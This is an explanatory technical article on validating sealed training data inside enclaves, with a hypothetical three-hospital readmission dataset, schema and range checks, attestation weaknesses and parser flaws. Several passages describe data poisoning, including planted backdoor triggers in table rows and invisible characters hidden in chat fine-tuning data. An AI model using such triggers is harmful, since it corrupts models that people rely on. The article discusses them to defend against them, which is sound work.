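# Schema, Range, Duplicate and Declared-Statistics Checks on Sealed Training Data

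## Sealed datasets and checks that no person watches

Training on sealed data lets several organisations train one machine-learning model on their combined records without showing those records to one another or to the company whose computers they use. Each organisation encrypts its dataset before handing it over. The dataset is decrypted only inside an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE), an area of memory that the processor shields from the machine's owner and operator. The enclave runs only code that all the parties have agreed on. A dataset supplied this way is a sealed contribution.

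People who train a model on ordinary data can inspect the data first and find problems such as an empty column, a file from the wrong year, or the same patient recorded forty times. When the data are sealed, only the contributor can inspect them. The agreed code can partly make up for this by running automatic checks before training starts. It can test whether the data have the agreed format, whether values lie in permitted ranges, whether records repeat, and whether the data match statistics that their owner declared beforehand.

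In a hypothetical example, three hospitals, A, B and C, want to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Each holds 20,000 patient rows with six fields: age in years, sex, weight in kilograms, blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, a diagnosis code, and a readmission label that is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. A model trained on all 60,000 rows would probably beat one trained on any single hospital's rows, but privacy law keeps the hospitals from simply pooling their files. *DEPA-Training*, from the Indian volunteer group iSPIRT, describes a similar case in which three pharmaceutical companies each have trial data on a few hundred patients with the same rare disease, and the patients consented to their data being used only by the company that ran their trial.

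### From the hospital to the training run

Hospital A first encrypts its file with a key it chooses and uploads the result to cloud storage. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) describe a complete system of this kind, CITADEL++, in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*. Nobody in this system has to trust the storage operator, because the operator holds only unreadable data.

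Before the hospital releases the key, it uses remote attestation to check what program is loaded on the machine that will use the key. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code loaded into it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The processor then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The hospital verifies the signature, compiles the published source code on its own computers, and compares the hash of the result with the signed one. If the two match, the distant machine has loaded the agreed program.

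A genuine report about one enclave is of little use if the hospital then sends its key to another. *PraaS* (Akkus, Rimac and Chen, 2024) addresses this by having the enclave generate a fresh key pair at start-up and put a hash of the public key in the signed report. The hospital encrypts its data key with that public key, and the private key needed to decrypt it never leaves the enclave. Binding a report to a connection is difficult, however. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to an encrypted internet connection. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one.

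The amount of code the hash covers also matters. On processors that protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), the report typically covers only the firmware that starts the machine. Chen and colleagues therefore embed the hashes of the operating-system kernel and its start-up files in that firmware, which checks the real files against those hashes as it loads them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel is phasing out SGX, the program-level enclave that PraaS uses, in favour of TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

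Once satisfied, the hospital releases the key. In CITADEL++, it sends the key to a distribution service that runs in an enclave. That service attests each training component, confirms that the planned session is the one the hospitals agreed to, and passes on the keys. It then discards them so that the model's owner cannot secretly run a second session on the same data. Oracle's *Protecting sensitive healthcare workloads with confidential computing on OCI* describes another arrangement, in which the hospital's own digital vault holds the key and releases it only after an attestation service returns a signed pass.

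The enclave code can now decrypt the file in protected memory, run the checks and, if the file passes, begin training. Chen and colleagues observe that enclaves can test datasets without breaking confidentiality, but they refer to PraaS for the method rather than building the checking stage.

### What the enclave guarantees

When all of this works, the hospitals are assured that nobody outside the enclave could read the records during processing and that the agreed program processed them. Both assurances depend on the hardware, and attacks on it have recently improved. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts that can forge attestation reports on Intel TDX after one brief visit to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that forges them on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

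Even with sound hardware, the trained model eventually leaves the enclave and carries some information about the records with it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points to a large literature on extracting training data from finished models and on testing whether a particular record was in that data. Chen and colleagues add calibrated random noise during training to limit this leakage.

Neither assurance concerns the quality of the data. Suppose hospital B fills its 20,000 rows with random numbers. The encryption still works, the attestation succeeds, the vault releases the key, and the agreed program trains on the random numbers. Akkus and colleagues identify a motive for something like this. A participant can contribute nothing useful and still benefit from the finished model, and the others will struggle to notice, because judging a dataset's usefulness means computing over data that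 they are not allowed to see. Attestation is evidence about the program, so any evidence about the data has to come from tests that the program runs.

### Blind checks

A blind check is an automatic test on data that no person can inspect, and it releases only a verdict or a limited summary. PraaS is close to a working example. A data owner sends an encrypted dataset to an enclave, which runs a small public program on it. The program might test that the file fits its schema (a machine-readable description of the fields, types, permitted categories and required entries), that ages are positive whole numbers below 100, or that each body-mass index agrees with the recorded height and weight. The enclave signs the result, and anyone with the signed result and the attestation report can verify it, even after the enclave has shut down.

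Ordinary data validation uses many of the same tests, but people can look at the data. An analyst plots the age column before writing the rule, then opens any row that fails. A hospital with 20,000 patients may well have treated a woman of 103, and an analyst who finds her row will change the rule and keep the row. The people who write a blind check have never seen the column, so they base the rule on what they expect hospital data to look like. No one at the other hospitals can open a failing row to learn whether it holds a very old patient or a typing error, so they have to decide in advance whether to reject the whole contribution, drop the row, or tolerate some number of failures.

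Akkus and colleagues make the check code available to both sides, so that the data's owner can look for leaks in it and the data's users can confirm that it tests what they care about. Hospital A can therefore run the same tests on its own premises before it seals anything, which will let an honest hospital find most of its mistakes but also let a dishonest one edit its file until every test passes.

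A check's output has to stay small, because printing the failing rows would reveal the sealed data. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little. Akkus and colleagues warn that a malicious check could copy private data into its result, and that an attacker could combine the results of several checks to learn what no single one reveals. The data's owner can refuse a check, cap the number of checks on a dataset or add random noise to the results. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a successor system that runs the check code without network access and gives it a single output folder. Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes comparable limits for database queries. Every organisation whose data a query uses must approve it, and a query can set a minimum group size so that the service leaves smaller groups out of the answer. That service is still in limited preview, and Microsoft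 tells customers not to use it for personal data.

Simple checks add very little time beyond that needed to get the data into the enclave. When Akkus and colleagues drew a random sample from a list of 5 million entries, the procedure took 267 seconds, of which computing and signing the result took about a quarter of a second. Most of the rest was spent encrypting, sending and decrypting the list, which sealed training requires anyway. Heavier analysis can take much longer. Akkus and Rimac needed under three minutes to summarise the columns of a 3.6-gigabyte text dataset, but almost three hours to count licences and comment languages in 6.2 gigabytes of program code.

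### Showing that the checked data are the trained data

A verdict is useful only if the data that passed are the same data used to train the model. Hospital B could submit a clean file for checking and a different one for training, or someone with storage access could try to swap the files between the two steps. Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, close the gap with hashes. One enclave examines a dataset D and signs a statement that contains the property p it found, for example the ratio of women to men, together with the hash h(D). A second enclave trains the model M and signs a statement that contains h(D) again. In simplified notation:

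- check: Sign( p, h(D) )
- training: Sign( h(M), h(architecture), h(D), h(settings) )

A verifier who has seen neither the data nor the model compares the two copies of h(D). If the copies match and the verifier trusts both enclaves, the model comes from a dataset with property p.

If code in the enclave hashed a file on disk and then read it from disk again for the computation, the machine's operator, who controls the disk, could change the file between the two reads. Duddu and colleagues prevent this by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory and using that copy for the computation. A training program can also refuse to start if the hashes don't match, which is better than leaving a verifier to discover the mismatch afterwards. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), which covers safety tests of finished models, the enclave similarly aborts if the model's hash differs from the attested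 one.

Data often change between checking and training for innocent reasons. If the code converts weights from pounds to kilograms or drops incomplete rows after the check, the hashes will no longer match. The simplest remedy is to run the checks on the converted version. Otherwise, the conversion needs a signed record, which the certificates in CACTEE can provide. Each certificate lists the hashes of the inputs, code and outputs, and can include earlier certificates for the inputs, so a verifier can follow a dataset through several steps. These remedies don't cover changes made before the check. To cover those, a hospital needs to have already published a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a dataset without revealing it.

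### Accidents, manipulation and the kinds of corruption

Corruption is any difference, intended or not, between the contributed data and what they should be. The kinds that matter here arise before the hospital hashes and seals the file. Tampering with the stored file afterwards changes its hash, so the hospital can detect it by comparing the hash in the signed result with its own.

Accidental and deliberate changes can produce identical data. If hospital C's glucose column is in millimoles per litre, its numbers are about eighteen times too small, and a check gives the same result whether a faulty export script or a saboteur caused the error. A faulty script makes the same mistake regardless of what the checks cover. Its errors are often crude, affecting a whole column or file, and the hospital wants to fix them once it knows. A saboteur, however, can read the check code and make changes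 that the checks don't cover. A high detection rate on accidental errors is therefore poor evidence that the same checks will stop a saboteur.

The most serious manipulation is poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The table lists poisoning alongside the other kinds of corruption that a sealed hospital file could contain.

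| Kind of corruption | Example in a hospital's 20,000 rows | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Structural damage | The weight column is missing, or a misplaced separator has moved glucose values into it | Accident |
| Wrong units or coding | Glucose of 99 appears as 5.5; sex uses the codes 1 and 2 where the other hospitals use 0 and 1 | Accident |
| Repetition | An export job ran twice, so 10,000 patients fill all 20,000 rows | Accident, or padding to reach the agreed size |
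| Substitution of another dataset | The hospital sends an old extract, or a public dataset in place of its own patients | Either |
| Changed labels | 1,000 patients who came back carry the label 0 | Either |
| Planted triggers | Every row with a weight of 77.7 and a glucose of 111 carries the label 0, so that the model learns to rate such patients as safe | Manipulation |
| Fabricated or selectively chosen records | A program invents plausible patients, or the hospital leaves out the ward with the worst results | Mostly manipulation, though careless selection happens too |

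These kinds differ in what a check would need for comparison. A check can find structural damage by comparing the file with its schema, and exact repetition by comparing rows within the file. Neither comparison will necessarily reveal a changed label. A row recording that a 71-year-old man did not return to hospital looks the same whether or not he did, and verifying it would require the hospital's admission records or the man's own account. Selective choice is even harder to detect, because every row that remains in the file can be true.

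## Format and schema checks

Once the enclave has decrypted hospital A's file, the agreed code can test whether the file parses. A file parses if its bytes follow the rules of a format such as CSV or JSON, so that a program can split them into rows and fields. The code can then test whether those rows conform to the schema. Both tests are mechanical and need only the file and the rules. It is harder to check whether the fields mean what they are supposed to mean under the schema. A program can at best find hints that something is wrong, because the number 68.5 looks the same whether it is a weight or a glucose reading.

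### A schema for the hospital table

Two patients could share all six fields of the readmission table, so the hospitals add a record number to serve as a key, a field whose value differs in every row. Their schema can then be quite short:

| Field | Type | Values per row | Permitted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| record_id | Text | Exactly one | Any, without repeats |
| age | Whole number | Exactly one | Any |
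| sex | Whole number | Exactly one | 0 (male) or 1 (female) |
| weight_kg | Decimal | None or one | Any |
| glucose_mg_dl | Decimal | None or one | Any |
| diagnosis | Text | Exactly one | A code from the agreed list of diseases |
| readmitted | Whole number | Exactly one | 0 (no) or 1 (yes) |

Consider a woman of 71 with heart failure who weighed 68.5 kilograms, had a glucose of 99 and did not return. Her row reads A-00017, 71, 1, 68.5, 99, I50.9, 0, and it passes. Changing one entry at a time gives these results:

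| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age is "seventy-one" | Fail | Wrong type |
| Sex is empty | Fail | Required entry missing |
| Diagnosis holds both I50.9 and E11.9 | Fail | Too many values |
| Sex is 2 | Fail | Category not permitted |
| A later row repeats A-00017 | Fail | Key not unique |
| Weight is empty | Pass | The field is optional |
| Age is 710 | Pass | The schema sets no numeric limits, which are the job of range checks |

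The code can apply most of these rules to one row at a time. For the uniqueness rule, it has to store every record number it has seen, which takes little memory for 20,000 rows. Data that passes this rule can still include the same woman twice, since an export that ran twice may have given her two record numbers.

The result also depends on how the loading code treats entries it can't read. Suppose hospital C separates fields with semicolons and writes decimals with a comma, as in 68,5. A strict loader reports an error, but a lenient one stores a missing value, and the row passes because weight is optional. The whole column could disappear this way. To prevent this, the loader should count failed conversions, and the schema should set a minimum share of filled entries. Deequ, Amazon's open-source library for testing data, supports such rules. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives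 the example of a column that must be at least 99% complete wherever another column's value exceeds ten.

The hospitals can discuss the schema openly because it contains no patient records. Databricks clean rooms, a commercial service for joint analysis, similarly let collaborators see the names and types of one another's columns but not the data in them. The report of a failed blind check can therefore usually include the column and the broken rule, so the hospital knows what to fix without anyone being shown a patient's entry.

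### Chat files for fine-tuning

Schemas work for text too. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, often uses a file with one conversation per line. Suppose the hospitals want a model that answers patients' questions after discharge. Each line of the training file is a JSON object containing a list of messages, each with a role and content. The schema could allow only the roles system, user and assistant, and require some text in every message. It could also allow a system message only at the start, and require user and assistant messages to alternate, beginning with the user and ending with the assistant.

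These rules reject a misspelt role, an empty answer, and a conversation that stops after the patient's question. They also catch an export that swapped the user and assistant labels throughout, because every conversation would then begin with a turn labelled assistant. But the file passes if each answer has shifted down one line, so that a question about stitches is followed by advice on blood thinners.

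A message's structure can also change after the schema check. Chat models use reserved sequences of characters to mark where each turn begins. If a patient's message contains such a sequence, the check finds one valid message, but poorly written training code may convert the sequence into a real marker and train on two messages. The agreed code can reject these messages or encode the sequence as ordinary text.

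### Hostile input and the parser

Before any check can run, a parser has to turn the file's bytes into rows and fields. The parser is the first code to handle bytes chosen by a single hospital, and it may run in the same protected memory that holds the other hospitals' decrypted records. If hospital B crafts a file that makes the parser run B's instructions, those instructions could copy hospital A's records or sign a passing result for a file that should have failed. Attestation would not reveal this, because the enclave did load the agreed program.

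On 1 April 2025, Wu reported a flaw of this kind in the Java library for Apache Parquet, a format that stores large tables column by column (*CVE-2025-30065*). A Parquet file includes a description of its fields, which can contain a schema written for Avro, another data format. In versions of the library up to 1.15.0, an attacker could run arbitrary code when the library parsed that schema, so a program could be compromised before it had validated any rows.

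The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, but F5 Labs found it of limited use to attackers. It was somewhat difficult to trigger and let them only load existing Java classes and call constructors that take a single piece of text. Version 1.15.1 tried to fix it by restricting which packages of code a schema could invoke, but a month later Wu (2025), in *CVE-2025-46762*, reported that the default list of trusted packages was still too permissive. According to Apache, this problem affected only programs that used the library's "specific" or "reflect" reading modes, and users could fix it by upgrading to version 1.15.2 or by emptying the list.

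When the hospitals approve the enclave code, they can confirm which version of the library it contains and which reading mode it uses, because they compile the code themselves. But every security update changes the hash, so all three hospitals have to approve the program again. Until they do, an enclave with the flawed library will still pass attestation.

Some file formats, by design, allow code to run when a file is loaded. Python's pickle format, which programmers use to save objects to disk, stores instructions for rebuilding each object. An instruction can import a function and call it with arguments that the file's author chose, so loading a hostile pickle file amounts to running a hostile program. A schema check can't prevent this, because it starts only after the file has loaded. The agreed code should accept only formats that hold plain data.

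Even with a plain format, the code can reduce the danger by fully recognising the input before processing it. Security researchers who work on this approach, known as language-theoretic security, recommend defining exactly which inputs are valid and writing a small recogniser that accepts or rejects the whole input. No other code acts on any part of the input until the recogniser has accepted all of it. For the hospital table, the recogniser might do the following:

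1. Reject a file above an agreed size.
2. Confirm that the bytes are valid text in the agreed encoding.
3. Confirm that every line has exactly seven fields.
4. Match each field against a strict pattern, such as one to three digits for age.
5. Pass the file on only if every line has succeeded.

The recogniser never repairs a malformed line, because that would require guessing what the sender meant, and an attacker can exploit the guess. Recognisers work best with simple formats. One for seven columns of short text can be small enough for the hospitals to review its code line by line, while one for all of Parquet would be a large program with its own bugs.

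The checking code and the training code can read different values from the same file if they use different parsers. Suppose a JSON record contains the field "readmitted" twice, first with the value 1 and then with 0. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The file's hash will match at both stages even if the model trains on values that nobody checked. Rejecting repeated field names prevents this, as does parsing the file once and giving the same table to both stages.

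These precautions can still fail, so it also helps to limit what a compromised parser can reach. Each hospital's file could have its own enclave, holding only that hospital's key. A malicious file might still forge a passing result for itself, but it could not read other hospitals' records.

### What a contributor can state in Croissant

The hospitals can write their schema in Croissant, an existing format for describing machine-learning datasets. The industry consortium MLCommons maintains the format and counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions (MLCommons, 2026). The description is separate from the data, so a hospital could publish it while keeping the records sealed. However, a description can include example records, which a hospital would have to invent or leave out.

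MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets contributors list each file with its format and hash, and each field with its type and source column. A key can consist of one or more fields. One table can refer to another, for example to require that every diagnosis code in the patient table come from a separate table of codes. Contributors can also specify a date's format, such as month, day, year, and attach summary statistics such as the number of records or the mean age. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, also lets them attach validation rules to fields.

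Croissant can also record what a category code means. One example in the specification assigns 0 to male and 1 to female, and another links each category to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of concepts. If hospital B declared 0 as female while A and C declared it as male, a program could find the disagreement before training. But the program would compare only the declarations, so it would miss the error if B declared 0 as male and its export script wrote 0 for women.

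A declaration can also be useless even though it is well formed. The specification's first example gives a SHA-256 hash with 32 hexadecimal digits, although a real one has 64. The format requires only text in that field, so a type check accepts the short value. Computing the file's hash and comparing it with the declared one would reveal the error, and the agreed code has to check every statement it can against the data in this way. The specification also leaves the interpretation of links to outside vocabularies to whoever uses the description, so the hospitals have to agree on how to interpret them.

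In 2025 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made Croissant descriptions mandatory in its datasets and benchmarks track, which received 1,995 submissions. Among initial submissions, 11.9% lacked licence information, 4.9% a description of the dataset and 3.5% its web address. Authors now have to run a tool that tests whether the Croissant description is valid, sufficiently complete and usable for loading the data, and NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if the description is invalid. Researchers who specialise in datasets evidently forget required fields, and a simple test for presence catches the omission, although it does not establish that a stated licence is the right one.

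### How well validation works in practice

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's data validation system, an early and influential example of schema checking. The system treats training data as a production asset that needs the same care as the algorithm. Its schema records storage types, but engineers can also note that a column of integers holds category codes or that a text column holds numbers. They can also mark a field as experimental, beta or in production, because the same fault is more serious in a field that a live product depends on.

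Google's open-source version, TensorFlow Data Validation, computes summary statistics for a dataset and compares them with the schema. For instance, it reports an anomaly when an integer field marked as true-or-false has a maximum above 1. This test would detect a stray 2 in the readmission label from the column's maximum alone, which suits a blind check because nobody will look at the offending row.

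The tool can also infer a schema from a sample of the data, and Deequ can infer its rules in the same way. Recent tests suggest that the inferred rules need a lot of correction. In *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework*, Dong, Palpanas and Sahri (2025) tested Deequ on 50 clean and 50 corrupted batches from a dataset of hotel bookings. The corrupted batches had typos, missing values or abnormal numbers in 20% of the entries in three columns. Deequ's automatic rules rejected every corrupted batch but also about 47 of the 50 clean ones. After manual tuning, Deequ classified all 100 correctly.

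Even after tuning, neither tool rejected any batch in which the fields contradicted one another, such as group bookings with babies but no adults. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Dong and colleagues tuned the tools themselves while presenting a rival method, and an expert who anticipated such contradictions could have written a rule to catch them.

Tuning the checks normally involves opening rejected batches to see which were false alarms, but each hospital can open only its own records. Rules inferred from hospital A's records may then reject hospital B's records for harmless differences, such as a diagnosis code that A has never used.

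*PrismaDV* tries to write more relevant rules by having a language model read the program that will use the data as well as a sample of the data. For example, if the program divides by a column's standard deviation, the column must not be constant. Chen, Phani and Schelter built 60 small data-processing programs and gave each one 25 corrupted batches, for 1,500 decisions in total. Some of the corruption made a program fail or misbehave, and the rest was harmless.

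| Method | False alarms among 827 harmless batches | Misses among 673 harmful batches |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ, automatic rules | 693 | 113 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation, automatic rules | 475 | 217 |
| Rules from a single prompt to GPT-5 | 752 | 12 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

PrismaDV raised far fewer false alarms than the others but missed 45% of the harmful batches. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5. The "harmless" batches also contained real errors that the program using them happened to tolerate, and a hospital might want to know about those too. The method does suit sealed training in one respect, because all the parties can read the training program and derive rules from it without seeing one another's data. They would still need a data sample, either from one hospital or invented.

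Commercial validation tools have so far used language models mainly to help write rules. Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues (2026) compared the public documentation of six products, including Deequ, in *Evaluating Data Quality Tools*. All six supported rules, two used language models to help write them, and none used a language model to check the data for errors of meaning. For a blind check, it is more convenient to use a language model to write rules than to examine the data, because the hospitals can read the rules before approving them and the enclave needs no language model.

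The quality of such rules varies with the data. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) reports scores between 0.59 and 1.00 for generated rules on ten datasets, where 1 means flagging every error and nothing else. On a hospital dataset, the rules scored 0.86, while ED2, an existing error detector, scored 0.99.

### Files that conform and are wrong

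If hospital A's export script writes glucose into the weight column and weight into the glucose column, the row for the 71-year-old woman gives her a weight of 99 kilograms and a glucose of 68.5. Both values are plausible decimals, and the row conforms to the schema. Matching columns by name instead of position would help if only their order had changed, but here the script has put the values under the wrong names.

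Tools that look for values out of place in their column don't help much either when two numeric columns have been completely swapped, because every value still resembles the others in its column. *Auto-Test* (2025), for example, learns what kind of value a column holds and flags exceptions, such as "Germany" in a column of state abbreviations.

A language model reading the rows might notice a problem, but there is evidence that such checks are unreliable. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced errors into information that people had extracted from ten documents, then asked a model to review it. The model didn't notice when the entries of two columns were swapped, or when rows were, and it even cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. Today's models are considerably stronger, but a model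 inside the enclave would have only the table, while the model in the study could also consult the original documents.

Reversed category codes are just as hard to detect. If hospital C records 1 for patients who were not readmitted and 0 for those who were, every label is wrong but still passes the schema check. The model then trains on reversed labels in a third of the combined data. The share of 1s in C's file would probably look odd next to the other hospitals' shares, but the schema doesn't specify what the share should be.

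The result of a date check depends heavily on the loader. Suppose the table also holds discharge and return dates, and hospital B writes the day first while the schema expects the month first. A strict loader reads the day as the month and rejects any date where it is above 12. There are 221 such days in a 365-day year, so if the dates are spread evenly, about 12,100 of the 20,000 rows fail and the hospital soon learns of its mistake.

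A lenient loader that guesses the day-month order for each date separately does more damage. It reads those 221 days correctly, and on 12 others, such as 5 May, the order makes no difference. The loader misreads the remaining 132 days, or about 7,200 discharge dates in 20,000 rows, and no row fails. A patient discharged on 2 April who returned on 10 April appears to have left on 4 February and come back on 4 October. If the training code computes the 30-day label from these dates, it labels this patient as not readmitted, even though they returned after eight days. Requiring year-month-day order removes the ambiguity from the file, but it can't correct a date that the hospital's own software had already misread.

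Two text entries can look identical but differ by an invisible character, such as Unicode's zero-width space. If a zero-width space follows the diagnosis code I50.9, the check rejects the entry because it no longer matches the agreed list. But the schema allows any text in the record number, so A-00017 with a zero-width space and A-00017 without one count as different keys, and a repeated row passes the uniqueness test. Requiring record numbers to consist of one letter, a hyphen and five digits prevents this.

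Free text, such as the content of chat messages, has no such pattern. A saboteur could hide invisible characters in it as a backdoor trigger, and an honest hospital could introduce them by copying from a web page. The code can reject all characters outside an agreed list, but the list has to suit the languages in the data. Standard Persian spelling, for example, uses an invisible character to separate letters within a word.

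## Value ranges and rules across fields

A row that lists a patient's age as 710 passes the hospitals' schema, because 710 is a whole number. A range check, which tests whether every value of a field lies between fixed limits, would reject that row. The hospitals have to agree on the limits before anyone seals a file. Suppose they allow ages from 0 to 115, weights from 30 to 250 kilograms and glucose from 20 to 1,000 milligrams per decilitre.

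A record can be impossible even when each of its values is valid on its own. For example, if the table also holds admission and discharge dates, a patient admitted on 12 March can't have been discharged from that stay on 9 March. A cross-field rule catches this by comparing entries in different fields. OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, has a rule that a visit must start on or before the day it ends. It also allows 60 days for paperwork after a patient's death and flags any record dated later than that.

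Genuine records sometimes break such rules. *Patient Event Sequencing*, from PEDSnet, a US network of children's hospitals, includes a rule that a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease should come before an order for dialysis. A record that breaks this rule may contain a documentation error, or the patient may have received the diagnosis at another hospital, whose files the hospital that ordered dialysis doesn't hold.

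A file that passes has no entry outside the limits and no combination that the rules forbid. It can still list a weight of 82 kilograms for a patient who weighs 95. However, the limits cap the size of any false entry, which limits how far false entries can move some statistics.

### How far false values can move an average

Suppose that m of the n records in a combined dataset are hostile, and that every value, honest or hostile, lies between a and b. Let H be the mean of the honest values and M the mean of the hostile ones. The mean of all n values is then

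((n − m)H + mM) / n

Subtracting H gives the amount by which the hostile records have moved the mean:

m(M − H) / n

H and M lie between a and b, so they differ by at most b − a. The hostile records can therefore move the mean by at most m(b − a)/n.

If 200 of the hospitals' 60,000 rows are hostile and allowed weights run from 30 to 250 kilograms, the hostile rows can move the mean weight by at most 200 × 220 / 60,000, or 0.73 kilograms. An upward shift that large would require every honest patient to weigh 30 kilograms and every hostile row to give 250. With a more realistic honest mean of 80 kilograms, 200 rows at the upper limit raise the mean by 0.57 kilograms. Without limits, a single row giving a weight of 6 million kilograms would raise it by about 100 kilograms.

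The bound is reassuring only when m is small. If hospital B invents all of its 20,000 rows, the same formula allows a shift of 73 kilograms. A range check does not limit m, because B can write as many false rows as it has agreed to supply.

The bound also depends on what the code does with rows that fail. Health networks often tolerate some failures, and OHDSI uses a default threshold of 1% for its upper-limit check. At that threshold, a file of 20,000 rows could pass with 200 out-of-range weights. If each were a million kilograms, the mean over all three hospitals would rise by more than 3,000 kilograms. The code can restore the bound by dropping the failing rows or by replacing each out-of-range value with the nearest limit, which is called clipping.

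Narrower limits tighten the bound. Allowing only weights from 40 to 150 kilograms would halve it, but the hospitals would lose or distort the records of patients outside that range.

The bound for the whole dataset constrains small groups within it very little. Suppose 100 honest patients share a rare diagnosis code, 20 of them were readmitted within 30 days, and the 200 hostile rows all carry the same code with the label 0. The readmission rate across all 60,000 rows barely changes, but the rate for that diagnosis falls from 20% to 6.7%. The same formula applies within the group, with n = 300.

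### Range checks on hidden contributions

In *Glimmers*, Lie and Maniatis (2017) proposed running such checks inside an enclave, using the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Each phone computes weights between 0 and 1 for pairs of words, and a service combines the weights from many users. To protect privacy, each phone adds a random number to each weight before sending it. The random numbers sum to zero across all the phones, so the service can compute the correct total without learning any user's weights.

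This masking also hides cheating. A user who wants the keyboard to promote a political slogan could send 538 where the service expects a number from 0 to 1. Among 1,000 users, that one entry would add about 0.54 to the average, and the service couldn't tell who caused it. The service can't rely on the user's software to check the value before masking it, because the user controls that software.

Lie and Maniatis proposed putting the check in an enclave on the user's device. The enclave checks that the weight is within the limits, then masks and signs it. The service accepts only signed contributions, so it would reject the 538. But the user can still submit an invented weight between 0 and 1. A stricter enclave program could also monitor the keyboard and compare the weights with what the user typed. A cheat would then have to fake the typing too, which is harder but still possible. The stricter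 program would also need access to more private data. A hospital equivalent might compare the readmission table with billing records, if the hospital were willing to supply them.

Lie and Maniatis also discuss hiding the checking code from the people it checks. Their example is a website that distinguishes humans from automated visitors without revealing how. A public auditing program would confirm that only one bit of information, human or not, leaves the enclave. The hospitals could hide some rules from one another in the same way, but they would then have to run code they had not read on their patients' records.

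Cryptography can enforce a range without protected hardware. In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), each client splits its number into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers. The shares add up to the original number, but any incomplete set reveals nothing about it. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and the servers combine their totals to get the overall sum.

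On its own, this scheme has the same weakness as the masked keyboard weights. Prio therefore requires each client to send a proof that its number is valid, which the servers can verify without seeing the number. For a whole number from 0 to 255, the client supplies the number x and its eight binary digits, all as shares. The proof establishes two things:

- Each digit d satisfies d(d − 1) = 0, which is true only if d is 0 or 1.
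- The digits, each multiplied by its power of two, add up to x.

No number outside 0 to 255 can meet both conditions. Proofs can also cover relations between fields. For example, to compute a variance, each client submits x and x², and the servers confirm that the second is the square of the first.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars that report their speeds. If the system allows 0 to 200 kilometres per hour, the servers will reject a report of 100,000, but a car travelling at 60 can still report 140. A dishonest client can therefore misreport only within the valid set. Its influence on a sum has the same kind of limit as a hostile row's influence on the hospitals' mean. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using conventional cryptographic proofs was 267 times slower.

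Prio keeps the data private if at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct result only if all of them are. If each of the three hospitals ran one server, hospital A could protect its own patients by running its server honestly, but hospital B could use its server to get its own invalid data accepted. An enclave avoids this problem because the hospitals all verify the same program, but they then have to trust the hardware.

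### Wrong units and inverted values

Range checks are most useful for catching large accidental errors, and unit errors are a good test of these checks. Whether a range check catches a wrong unit depends on how far the conversion moves typical values relative to the width of the permitted range.

| Fault | Correct value | Value in the file | Permitted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose in millimoles per litre | 99 mg/dL | 5.5 | 20 to 1,000 | Fail |
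| The same fault, very high glucose | 450 mg/dL | 25 | 20 to 1,000 | Pass |
| Weight in pounds | 80 kg | 176.4 | 30 to 250 | Pass |
| The same fault, heavy patient | 120 kg | 264.6 | 30 to 250 | Fail |
| Inverted pixel brightness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | Pass |

If hospital C sends glucose in millimoles per litre, nearly all of its values fall below the minimum of 20 and the file fails. The hospital can use a report that almost every glucose value is too low to find the problem. Silently dropping the failing rows would be much worse, because the only rows left would be from patients with glucose above 360 milligrams per decilitre, and their dangerously high readings would look dangerously low.

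Only the lower limit can catch a conversion error that makes values too small, and some published limits would not catch one. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records* lists a lower limit of 0 for several blood tests, including albumin. Albumin values that a conversion error has made too small will pass that check however large the error is.

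Weight in pounds is harder to catch because the conversion factor is only 2.2. The wrong value passes for any patient who weighs less than about 113 kilograms. If the true weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 kilograms and a standard deviation of 18, about 97% of the wrong values pass. The 3% that fail would exceed a 1% tolerance but not a 5% tolerance, and they are a useful hint if the code reports their number. A mean weight declared in advance would make the mistake obvious.

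A cross-field rule can help if the file also includes height. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, which examined records from a Florida health system, treated a body-mass index above 12 and below 70 as plausible. A person 1.70 metres tall who weighs 80 kilograms has an index of 27.7. If the file gives the weight in pounds, the calculated index is 61, which still passes. With the same error, anyone of that height who weighs more than 92 kilograms fails. If all the patients were 1.70 metres tall, the rule would reject about a quarter of them, compared with 3% for the weight limits alone.

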